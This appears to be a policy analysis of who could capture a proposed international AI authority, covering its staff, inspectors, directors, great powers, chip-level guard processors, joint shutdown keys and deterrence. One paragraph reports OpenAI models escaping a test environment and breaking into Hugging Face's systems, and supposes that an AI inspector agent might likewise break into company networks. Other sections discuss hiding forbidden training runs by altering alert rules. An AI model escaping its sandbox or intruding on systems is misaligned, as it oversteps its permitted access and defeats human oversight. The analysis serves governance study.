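Staff would also have jobs and budgets to protect. An agency can ask for more money if it keeps finding violations, and may lose staff if it reports years of perfect compliance. Under the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, the ban on superintelligence lasts until researchers can build it safely. The secretariat would presumably advise the council on when that had happened, and saying that it had would put many of the secretariat's own people out of work.

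The staff's influence would come from their discretion. Inspectors would decide which racks to open, how long to pursue an odd electricity reading, and whether to call it "unexplained" or "inconsistent with the declared use". The council would usually see only their report. Under the model treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website, the Director-General can also create or close technical divisions and propose changes to the technical definitions. As with IMF loans, whoever writes the proposal settles much of the outcome.

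That treaty also gives the Director-General the kind of thirty-day emergency power over compute limits that Scher and colleagues propose. Its text does not stop a Director-General from issuing a slightly different change every month, so the staff could keep a stricter limit in place until a majority of the council told them to stop.

*Deference or Disregard*, a paper on UN peacekeeping by Oksamytna and Lundgren, proposes that a secretariat's influence depends on how far its expertise exceeds that of national officials. If this is right, the authority's staff would have little influence over the United States and China, which have their own laboratories and testing institutes, but much more over the many countries with no AI experts.

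### Directors who defied a great power

In March 2003, Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, told the UN Security Council that documents describing an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were not authentic. This undercut one of the American arguments for war, but the United States invaded Iraq within two weeks. The United States later tried to deny ElBaradei a third term but found too little support, and the agency's members reappointed him in 2005.

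José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, was the first Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects chemical sites. Its members renewed his term by acclamation in May 2000. On March 21, 2002, the United States asked the OPCW's Executive Council to call for his resignation. The motion needed the votes of two thirds of all 41 members and failed, with 17 for, 5 against and 18 abstentions. The United States then called a special session of the full membership, where abstentions did not count. On April 22 the session dismissed Bustani by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions.

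- Executive Council: 17 of 22 votes cast (77 percent), but 17 of 41 members (41 percent)
- full membership: 48 of 55 votes cast (87 percent), but 48 of the 98 states taking part (49 percent)

Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Diplomatic Offensive Removes OPCW Director-General* (2002) called José Bustani's removal one of the most traumatic episodes in the history of arms control. The two sides still disagree about the reason. The United States accused Bustani of poor financial management, secrecy and destroying staff morale. Bustani has said that Washington wanted him out because he was trying to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty, and inspections there would have weakened the case for war. He also alleged that the United States, which paid more than a fifth of the budget, had threatened to stop paying if he stayed.

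Bustani appealed to the ILO Administrative Tribunal, which hears employment disputes at international bodies. Its judges ruled the dismissal unlawful in *Judgment No. 2232*, delivered in July 2003. They found the stated reasons "extremely vague" and warned that officials would be vulnerable to pressure if member states could remove a director at will. They awarded him his lost pay and 50,000 euros in further damages. He had not asked for his job back, and his successor had already been in office for about a year, so the United States still got the change of director it wanted.

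A few words in an AI authority's charter could make its head easier or harder to dismiss. The model treaty requires a two-thirds majority of its fifteen-seat council to recall the Director-General, but it does not say two thirds of what. If it means all members, ten must agree, and six friendly states could protect a corrupt director. If it means votes cast, five votes to two would be enough if the other eight abstained. On the two-member council that Scher and colleagues propose, decisions need consensus, so a Director-General who favored China could stay in office as long as China wished.

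Staff below the leadership can also leak internal documents. In March 2019, the OPCW concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe that a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, had been used as a weapon in the Syrian town of Douma the year before. Someone then leaked an assessment by an OPCW engineer who doubted that the gas cylinders had fallen from the air. Russia and Syria presented the leak as proof of a cover-up. The leak embarrassed the OPCW, but it stood by its conclusion, and in 2023 its investigators blamed the Syrian air force for the attack.

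### The UN inspectors in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. Governments lent it most of its experts and kept paying them, an arrangement called secondment. UNSCOM also relied on governments for intelligence, because Iraq was hiding weapons from it.

The inspectors began to eavesdrop on the security units around Saddam Hussein, which they suspected of moving the weapons. Scott Ritter, an inspector and former US Marine, persuaded Israel's intelligence service to supply radio scanners, and inspectors carried them around Iraq in backpacks, according to TIME. Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who ran UNSCOM until 1997, insisted that the UN controlled the operation. Ritter agreed that it did until March 1998. In his account, archived by the Global Policy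 Forum, the United States then pressed Britain and Israel to stop helping and took over the eavesdropping. Ekeus's successor, the Australian Richard Butler, approved.

The story became public in January 1999, when Gellman (1999) reported in the *Washington Post* that UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan had obtained what he regarded as convincing evidence that inspectors had helped American efforts to undermine the Iraqi government. Annan's spokesman replied that he had "no evidence of any kind" that UNSCOM had assisted American intelligence, and Butler also denied it, according to another report archived by the Global Policy Forum. Two days later, Lippman and Gellman (1999), in *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM*, cited American and UN officials who confirmed that the United States had listened to the Iraqi units for nearly three years, using equipment the inspectors had secretly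 installed.

In March, Gellman reported that, in a separate operation, American intelligence services had placed their own agents and equipment in UNSCOM's teams for three years to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military without the commission's knowledge. The Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* pointed out that this eavesdropping was unrelated to finding forbidden weapons. Annan, Butler and Ekeus said they had not known about it, and the White House and State Department declined to comment. Gellman's report relies on unnamed officials and classified documents, so its details are hard to check.

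In that operation, the United States used secondment as a convenient way to get the inspectors' access to Iraq, and had no need to change what UNSCOM concluded about Iraq's weapons. Access to AI data centers would be much more valuable. An American technician who installed a monitoring device in a Chinese facility could map the network for a later hacking attack, or perhaps copy a model's weights, and a Chinese technician could do the same in Virginia or Texas.

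UNSCOM's inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and never returned. The spying reports did not cause the withdrawal, because Iraq had already stopped cooperating, but the Arms Control Association thought they might have fatally undermined the commission's credibility. A year later the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new body whose inspectors were UN employees, paid from Iraqi oil revenue. They entered Iraq in November 2002 and had found no stockpiles of forbidden weapons when the invasion ended their work. This suggests that more independent staff can produce more trustworthy findings but can't make a government act on them.

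### Loaned experts and refused inspectors

Governments also pay for experts to work at the IAEA, which calls them cost-free experts. They often develop the software and methods of analysis that inspectors use to judge whether a country has broken the rules, though they don't make that judgment themselves. A government that lent an AI authority the engineers who wrote its detection software would know what the software missed.

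An agency's leaders can be sympathetic to a government without being its paid agents. In October 2009, American diplomats in Vienna reported to Washington that Yukiya Amano, the Japanese diplomat about to become head of the IAEA, was "solidly in the U.S. court" on every key strategic decision, including Iran. WikiLeaks published the cable the next year. Diplomats may exaggerate their own influence, and Amano always maintained that he was impartial. Still, Dijkstra argues that states may collude with like-minded secretariats at the expense of other states, citing NATO's intervention in Libya in 2011 and the EU's military operation in Chad in 2008.

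Powerful states sometimes favor independent staff, perhaps because they expect to have more informal influence over them. When governments designed the UN Environment Programme in 1972, the United States wanted its secretariat to have as much autonomy as possible. Developing countries, which expected to have less informal influence over the staff, wanted governments to control it closely. American support for a strong and independent AI secretariat would therefore be weak evidence that the United States meant to leave it alone.

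States can also shape an inspectorate by keeping people out. Iran refused 38 IAEA inspectors in January 2007, a month after the Security Council imposed sanctions on it, and barred others in 2023. After UNSCOM, governments understandably fear spies, but the right to refuse inspectors also lets them punish diligence. An inspector who asks awkward questions may lose access to the country they know best, while a more tolerant colleague keeps the job. If the authority had few people who could read training code, refusing a dozen of them might stall an investigation.

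### Does an official's nationality change decisions?

Governments compete for senior posts as if holding them brought influence. The Global Observatory's *Why Race and Gender Matter in National Monopolies at the UN* (2024) describes how France has monopolized the leadership of the UN's peacekeeping department, the United States its political department, and Russia its counter-terrorism office.

Between 1965 and 2005, the share of the world's population living in Western Europe, North America north of Mexico, Australia and New Zealand fell from 18 percent to 13 percent, but their nationals' share of the UN's roughly 80 most senior posts rose from 41 percent to 45 percent. Sweden, with about 0.1 percent of the world's people, held an average of 4.3 percent of the posts, while China held about 1 percent. Investment in diplomacy is the most reliable predictor of a country's share. A country whose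 share of the world's embassies rose by one percentage point could expect its share of senior posts to rise by 0.6 to 0.7 points. This does not show that embassies win the posts, since a government that wants influence may both open embassies and seek senior posts.

Leaders also attract staff from their own countries. In 25 UN agencies between 1996 and 2022, a country had significantly more staff in an agency when one of its nationals ran it. Over a similar period, however, UN staff as a whole became more representative of the world's population.

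It is harder to show that these appointments change what an organization does. The best evidence comes from the European Union, where the economists Kai Gehring and Stephan Schneider found that a country received about one percentage point more of the entire EU budget, worth some 850 million euros a year, when one of its nationals was the commissioner in charge of farm spending. At the World Bank, Ashwin Kaja and Eric Werker found that developing countries with a seat on the executive board received about twice as much from the bank's main lending arm, or about $60 million more. But they found no significant effect on loans from the bank's fund for the poorest countries. Board members also openly represent governments, so this is only indirect evidence about staff.

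Loaned staff may be less of a problem than leaders. Jarle Trondal and colleagues surveyed national officials on loan to the European Commission and found that most were guided more by their department and profession than by their home government. But officials might not admit to disloyalty in a survey. The finding also may not apply to inspectors, because many people review each Commission decision, while two inspectors in a data center might be the only ones who saw a suspicious machine.

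### Who could do the work?

An authority could train ordinary engineers to count chips and check seals. Specialists who could judge a company's training code are much rarer, and nobody has a reliable count of them. Stephen McAleese estimated in 2025 that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety. Some researchers who build models could do the job too, so the pool is probably a few thousand. Hiring 200 of these specialists would be equivalent to hiring a third of McAleese's total.

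Governments have already recruited from the AI laboratories. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, came from Google DeepMind and had worked at OpenAI before that. Paul Christiano, who had led safety research at OpenAI, became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024. People also move the other way. Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute's first director, left in early 2025 and joined Anthropic.

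These moves give governments knowledge they could hardly get otherwise, but they also mean that inspectors might be judging former colleagues, future employers, or companies whose shares they still own. The pay gap makes this worse. In 2025, Sam Altman said Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million, which no international body could match.

Evidence from finance suggests that the prospect of an industry job can make staff softer or tougher on firms, depending on how they expect to win it. Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia found that credit analysts inflated their ratings of firms that were about to hire them. But Ed deHaan and colleagues mostly found that American securities lawyers who later joined private law firms had been tougher while in government, apparently because toughness advertised their skill. An AI inspector hoping to join OpenAI would have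 a reason to go easy on the company, while one hoping to join an auditing firm would have more reason to be tough.

### When staff act together

AI specialists have overturned a governing body's decision before. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them, unless he returned. He was back within five days, and most of the board left. The employees also had money at stake, because they hoped to sell shares at a high price. An AI authority's experts would have similar job options elsewhere, though governments could lend replacements from their own institutes.

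Specialists can also organize across rival companies. In February 2026, more than 200 Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon, according to Awesome Capital's *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). The signers accused officials of trying to divide the companies, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand". TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* noted that their employers were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected.

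A much larger letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), followed in July. It asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Employees of the leading AI companies had added 1,171 signatures at one early count and 1,324 on August 2 (Willison, 2026). Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organize the letter.

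The letter is weaker evidence of staff power than these numbers make it seem. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the idea (Gold 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*), so most signers were not defying their employers. Only 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a 2024 letter that criticized the companies. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from speaking out (South China Morning Post, *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*).

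The July letter's signatories also disagree about what should come next. In The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google calls deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, though he prefers a plan to a panicked response. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI hopes the new rules won't become excessive. These specialists could probably unite to support creating an authority, but they would find it harder to agree on a secret plan for running one. Still, the letter shows that they can find each other quickly, which might help them expose a government that pressed inspectors to lie.

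### Automating the inspectors

Staff are hardest to capture when there are many of them. Scher and colleagues want inspectors to have continuous physical access to the chips at first, while engineers develop tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips that would reduce the need for inspections. If the authority watched 500 sites with two posts at each (both invented numbers), it would need about 5,000 people, because staffing one post around the clock takes about five. The IAEA has roughly 300 inspectors.

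Now suppose that the chips reported on themselves and a team of four visited each site for three days a month:

- visits: 500 sites × 12 months × 4 people × 3 days = 72,000 working days a year
- inspectors needed, at 200 working days each: 72,000 ÷ 200 = 360

The authority would also need engineers to write the rules that decide which activity triggers an alert, perhaps 30 of them.

To hide forbidden runs at five sites under the first system, a government would need all 50 people stationed there to keep quiet. If each had a 10 percent chance of speaking out, independently of the others, the chance that nobody would is 0.9⁵⁰, or about half a percent. Under the automated system, it might need only three engineers to change an alert rule, which could hide runs at all 500 sites. The chance that all three would keep quiet is 0.9³, or 73 percent. In practice, colleagues influence one another, so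 50 people chosen for their loyalty might be as likely to keep quiet as three.

Automation would also remove some of UNSCOM's weaknesses. Software on a chip can't bring in a scanner as an inspector with a backpack can, and its records are easier to check than an inspector's memory. The United States and China could each run their own copy of the analysis on the same data and investigate any differences. Without a second copy, a few people would control what everyone else could see, which is the danger that Davidson and his co-authors describe when AI replaces soldiers and officials.

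If the authority used AI agents as inspectors, it would also have to control them. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said the models were looking for solutions to the test, according to The Decoder. An agent told to find hidden chip clusters might similarly break into a company's network, and the council would then have to decide whether to use what it found.

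### Rating the staff

For staff who serve a government or firm, the motive is that of their sponsor.

| Staff | Motive | Leverage | Most they could probably achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors acting for themselves | Medium | Low | Harsher or milder findings in single cases |
| Director-General acting alone | Medium | Medium | Temporary changes to thresholds |
| Staff serving a government | High | Medium | Spying, blocking, some steering |
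| Staff serving a firm | High | Medium | Advance warning of inspections, or blocking |
| Engineers who run automated inspection | Low | High until discovered | Blocking or steering |
| Engineers who run a custodian's models | Low | High | Theft of the models, or takeover with a government's help |

Inspectors acting for themselves would have little leverage because they need the council to act on their findings, and a government that doubts them could send its own experts to check. Engineers would have little motive because most of them could earn more elsewhere and would risk prison. A government could change that by offering them money or protection, or by threatening their relatives at home. In a custodian, where a few dozen people might be able to copy the world's strongest models, recruiting one of them could be enough.

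## How does the design of the authority change who is best placed?

The United States would be best placed to capture an inspectorate, because an inspectorate would need chip exports and intelligence. The United States and China would be equally well placed to capture a two-member council, because it would need the consent of both governments. The state hosting the main site would be best placed to capture a custodian, because a custodian would need land, hardware and engineers.

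The table collects the earlier ratings. The rating for a leader's inner circle draws on the June order against Anthropic, which only a few officials had to approve.

| Actor | Motive | Leverage | Most it could probably achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | High | High | Blocking, steering an inspectorate's penalties, or takeover of a custodian on its soil |
| China | High | High as a host, medium as a supplier | Blocking, or takeover of a custodian on its soil |
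| United States and China together | High | High while they agree | Exempting themselves and steering against others |
| A leader's inner circle in either country | High | High while it controls the government | Blocking, some steering |
| Pax Silica | Medium | High with the United States, medium without it | Steering an inspectorate's penalties |
| Model developers | High | Medium, high over a custodian | Lenient thresholds, or steering |
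| Chip designers | High | Medium, up to high over a custodian | Weaker hardware monitoring, or delay |
| Cloud operators | Medium | Medium | Steering against rival tenants |
| Chipmakers | Medium | Low, high over a custodian | Delay |
| Staff serving a government | High | Medium | Spying, blocking, some steering |
| Engineers who run the authority's systems | Low | High until discovered | Steering, or takeover of a custodian with a government's help |
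| Taiwan | High | Low alone, medium with American support | Better inspection terms |
| UAE | Medium | Low alone, medium with American support | Blocking with American support |
| South Korea, Netherlands, Japan | Low to medium | Medium, slightly less for Japan | Delay |
| European Union, Malaysia | Medium | Low, medium over a custodian on their soil | Delay |
| Finnish–Norwegian group | Low | Low to medium | Shaping the charter |

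### Three rankings

| Rank | Inspectorate | Great-power council | Custodian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | United States | United States and China, level | The state hosting the main site |
| 2 | China | | Engineers who run the models, with a government behind them |
| 3 | Model developers | Leading American and Chinese developers | The developer hired to build the models |
| 4 | Allied chip exporters acting together | Staff serving either government | Chip-making states |

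An inspectorate needs governments to tell it where to look and to punish what it finds. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026), a paper on veto powers in AI governance, notes that the IAEA's discoveries of covert nuclear work in Iraq and Iran depended partly on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers. Washington could supply both the tips that start an inspection and the export ban that follows. China could refuse inspectors and frighten exporters, but its tips would achieve less because an export ban, the inspectorate's main penalty, would hardly affect the United States. Developers come third because the inspectors would need their experts. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) lists capture by industry among the dangers that any AI agency modelled on the IAEA would have to plan for.

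The council that Scher and colleagues propose can act only when Washington and Beijing agree. The United States could not use its control of chip exports to turn the council against China, because China would veto the decision. Chip exporters such as South Korea drop out of the top four. The two members could jointly invite other governments to debate and show them sensitive information, but those governments would have no vote. A developer that wants to block a decision would need to persuade only its own government, while one that wants a threshold raised would need to persuade both.

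A custodian needs a site, a steady supply of chips and people who can run its models. A great power that hosted the machines would already have the site and could hold it by force. A great power without a site would be less well placed than the engineers, who matter far more under a custodian than under the other two forms of authority because they could copy the models. If the host were a small neutral state, whichever stronger country could reach the site soonest would be best placed.

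### Who would be stronger together

Foreign inspectors would struggle against a home state and its firms acting together, because the firms have the information and the government can refuse visas. American developers have no federal duty to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, according to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo. The main American testing center has $15 million a year, while its British counterpart has almost $90 million. The American center could spend about $250,000 on each of the 59 notable models that American developers released in 2025. The Chinese government has sent officials into Chinese laboratories to discuss holding back the strongest models, but many of China's best experts work at private institutes that have no right to see a company's models or logs.

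A firm and its government would stay allied as long as the firm wanted protection from inspectors and the government wanted a national lead. They would split if the government protected that firm but not its competitors, who could then tell the authority what they knew. A government that depends on its firms for information may also not know what it is protecting.

Washington and Beijing could agree to exempt their own laboratories without leaving much evidence. Their November understanding that humans must take part in military decisions did not appear in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

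Fear of an unrestrained race would hold them to a shared limit on AI. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, give a simple model of this. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each side, winning a race is worth W, and losing is worth nothing. A race ends in a catastrophe for both with probability d. If the side that cheats first would otherwise win with probability p, cheating pays when W × (1 − d) × p is greater than 1:

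- if W = 1.5 and d = 10 percent, cheating pays when p is above 74 percent
- if W = 2 and d = 10 percent, cheating pays when p is above 56 percent

The result depends heavily on W, which nobody can measure. The model also assumes that defeat by a rival is as bad as a catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie concede that this is unrealistic and that cheating could be more tempting than their figures suggest.

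If each government stopped inspecting the other's laboratories, a cheat could build a longer lead before anyone noticed, and p would rise. The two could therefore safely exempt only projects too small to decide the race, because a larger exemption would probably split them.

If the authority is a custodian of AI models, the most dangerous combination is a host state with recruits on the staff. The host's soldiers can hold the building but may not know how to run the systems inside, while engineers on the staff can copy the models but need somewhere safe to take them. The host could recruit those engineers through money, patriotism or threats. It would still need them for months after the seizure, and during that time they could demand more or try to leave.

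For factories that make secure chips, Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping a representative of each major bloc on site at all times and checking staff for links to intelligence services. A custodian could do the same in its control rooms. To seize control, the host would then have to recruit or remove those representatives too, though some of them might be spies, as in Iraq.

### Safeguards and what they cost

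Dividing a custodian's machines among rival hosts would make it more like the council, since each host could withhold its share but none could command the whole. But if the sites ran the same models, each new site would give thieves another place to steal them. If each of three sites had a 2 percent chance of a theft in a year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one theft would be 1 − 0.98³, or about 6 percent.

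Using several suppliers would make it harder to hide a flaw in the monitoring hardware. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. They propose a guard processor on each AI chip to check how the chip is used and enforce rules on it. Two rival blocs could each make a guard processor for the same chip, which would lock if the two processors' outputs differed.

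Requiring each chip to carry security processors from both blocs that must agree might raise the cost of security from 5 percent to 10 percent of the chip's price. At about $31,000 a chip and 13.3 million H100-equivalents added in 2025, the increase would be roughly $20 billion a year. The design would weaken Nvidia and strengthen China, which would become a supplier. It would also give both blocs a new way to block the authority, because either could build its processor to disagree on command and shut the chip down.

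Joint keys would prevent one government from controlling a shutdown switch. Suppose that three powers hold keys and that every AI chip stops unless enough of them renew its license every three months. If k of n holders must sign to keep the chips running, any n − k + 1 of them can stop the chips by refusing:

| Signatures needed to keep chips running | Who can shut them down | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
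| 1 of 3 | All three together | One friendly power can protect a violator |
| 2 of 3 | Any two | Two powers can make demands of the third |
| 3 of 3 | Any one | One power can hold everyone to ransom |

Aarne and Petrie would require all the key-holders to sign a new rule but only a majority to extend the old ones, so that a quarrel would not stop the world's chips. With three key-holders, two would be enough for an extension. If one were enough, a government could secretly renew the old rules for its own data centers after everyone else had accepted stricter ones. The chips could also fall back on a basic set of permitted uses when a license ran out, which would make a shutdown less useful as a threat. Aarne and Petrie expect this to be very hard to build at first.

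Limits on secondment would close the route that American intelligence used in Iraq. If the authority paid all its own staff, it would have to compete with AI companies for a few thousand qualified people. It could instead let loaned engineers build its tools but not choose inspection sites, and it could show the tools' code to every member. Such limits would help an inspectorate more than Scher and colleagues' council, where the American and Chinese inspectors would openly represent their governments and neither side would expect the other's to be neutral.

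Term limits also affect who has influence over the director. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the Director-General could serve two four-year terms, and a director who wanted the second would have to please both governments. In 1996, the United States vetoed a second term for the UN's secretary-general, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, although the other 14 members of the Security Council voted for him. A single seven-year term would remove that pressure. But a bad director could stay longer, and a good one would start looking for another job near the end, perhaps with a company the authority inspects.

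A right of exit discourages steering and takeover, because members could leave if whoever captured the authority abused them, but it also makes blocking easier. Any party can leave the NPT on 90 days' notice, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) calls this a core weakness of the nuclear safeguards. At the speeds Scher and colleagues assume, a state that left an AI treaty with 100,000 H100s, about 5 percent of China's estimated stock, could perform about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in its first three months, 40 times the compute used to train GPT-4.

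Rules built into the chips would slow such an exit, because a state could leave only gradually, by making new chips without the guard processor. Aarne and Petrie note that no country has a complete supply chain for the most advanced chips. But the rules would also make it harder for members to escape a captured authority. Worse, a state that had secretly learned to bypass the rules could refuse to sign any changes, leaving every other country bound by the existing rules.

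### Could members stop a captured authority?

The plan for multi-sovereign deterrence allows that capture might succeed despite such safeguards. To impose harsher penalties, the custodian would need broader support from its members, but they could still stop the custodian without its consent by using the remote switch or attacking its data centers.

These powers would probably work against a captor like the UAE, because a fairly small attack can stop a data center. In March 2026, Iranian strikes took two of the three zones in Amazon's UAE region offline and damaged a site in Bahrain, according to Tom's Hardware's *Drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE and Bahrain*. The article cites the Uptime Institute's description of the strikes as the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports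 that the outages disrupted banking and payments.

But the work a data center runs can continue elsewhere after the site is stopped. Amazon urged its customers to move critical work out of the region, according to Fox Business' *Amazon data centers damaged by drone strikes in the Middle East*. A captor with a second site could move a stolen model just as easily. The plan also works only if the data centers stay exposed, and a government that expected an attack would harden them, as the UAE is now doing with its own new sites.

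The remote switch would be least reliable against the United States, whose companies design most of the chips and would know the most about disabling it. Aarne and Petrie warn that a single software flaw might let a state unlock huge numbers of chips at once. If the American government found such a flaw, it could unlock its own chips while the switch still worked on other countries' chips.

Attacking American data centers would also mean attacking a nuclear power. Under the plan, states would try trade restrictions, cyberattacks and sabotage before missiles. Russia or China might use missiles if they believed a captured model threatened their survival, but the threat would be credible only in the most extreme cases. It would not deter the American or Chinese government from quietly steering the custodian for years.

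The United States would probably not accept the switch, because it would let a minority of foreign governments turn off American data centers. On November 19, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that his country opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026). Members' powers to stop the authority would therefore defend well against a rogue director or a mid-sized host, but poorly against the two countries most likely to take it over.

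### Is an authority too weak to capture also too weak to enforce?

Most of these safeguards take power away from the authority, so a critic could say that a body too weak to be worth capturing would also be too weak to enforce its rules. This is right for some powers. For example, whoever has the legal power to switch off a forbidden data center can also use it to switch off a rival's.

The authority doesn't have to punish the violations it finds, though, because members can do that themselves. Aarne and Petrie compare an agreement that only checks how chips are used with one that builds rules into them. The first adds almost no new power to restrict anyone, so it gives a government little to abuse. They also think it would usually be more stable, because if one side cheated, the other could respond at once without having to get around the rules built into its own chips. But every country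 would still have many unrestricted chips, so the race could restart very quickly if the agreement collapsed.

Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that an agreement only needs to make cheating detectable and its consequences severe enough that complying is the rational choice. The US and Chinese governments would agree in advance on warning signs, such as a rapid rise in how much AI research AI systems do by themselves, and on which work would slow or stop when they appeared.

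Wagman used to chair a group at the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. The Task Force cannot fine anyone, but it has strong effects because banks and investors react to its "grey list" of countries with poor controls. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, in a 2021 working paper for the IMF, estimated that a listing cut the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP. The Task Force has been less effective against a major power. It suspended Russia's membership in 2023, but over the next two years it did not put Russia on its grey list or its black list, despite Ukraine's repeated requests.

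Whoever captured a body that only inspects and reports could hide or invent violations. Sending the raw records to several rival governments at once would make both harder. Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, technical staff would already share what they learn about declared training runs with both Washington and Beijing. The captor could still influence which sites the inspectors visited.

Such a body could work against most countries, because the United States, China or the chip exporters could punish a violator it had exposed. If the violator were the United States or China, the body could do little more than warn the other. On Aarne and Petrie's first set of numbers, the warning would have to come before the violator's chance of winning the race passed about three quarters.
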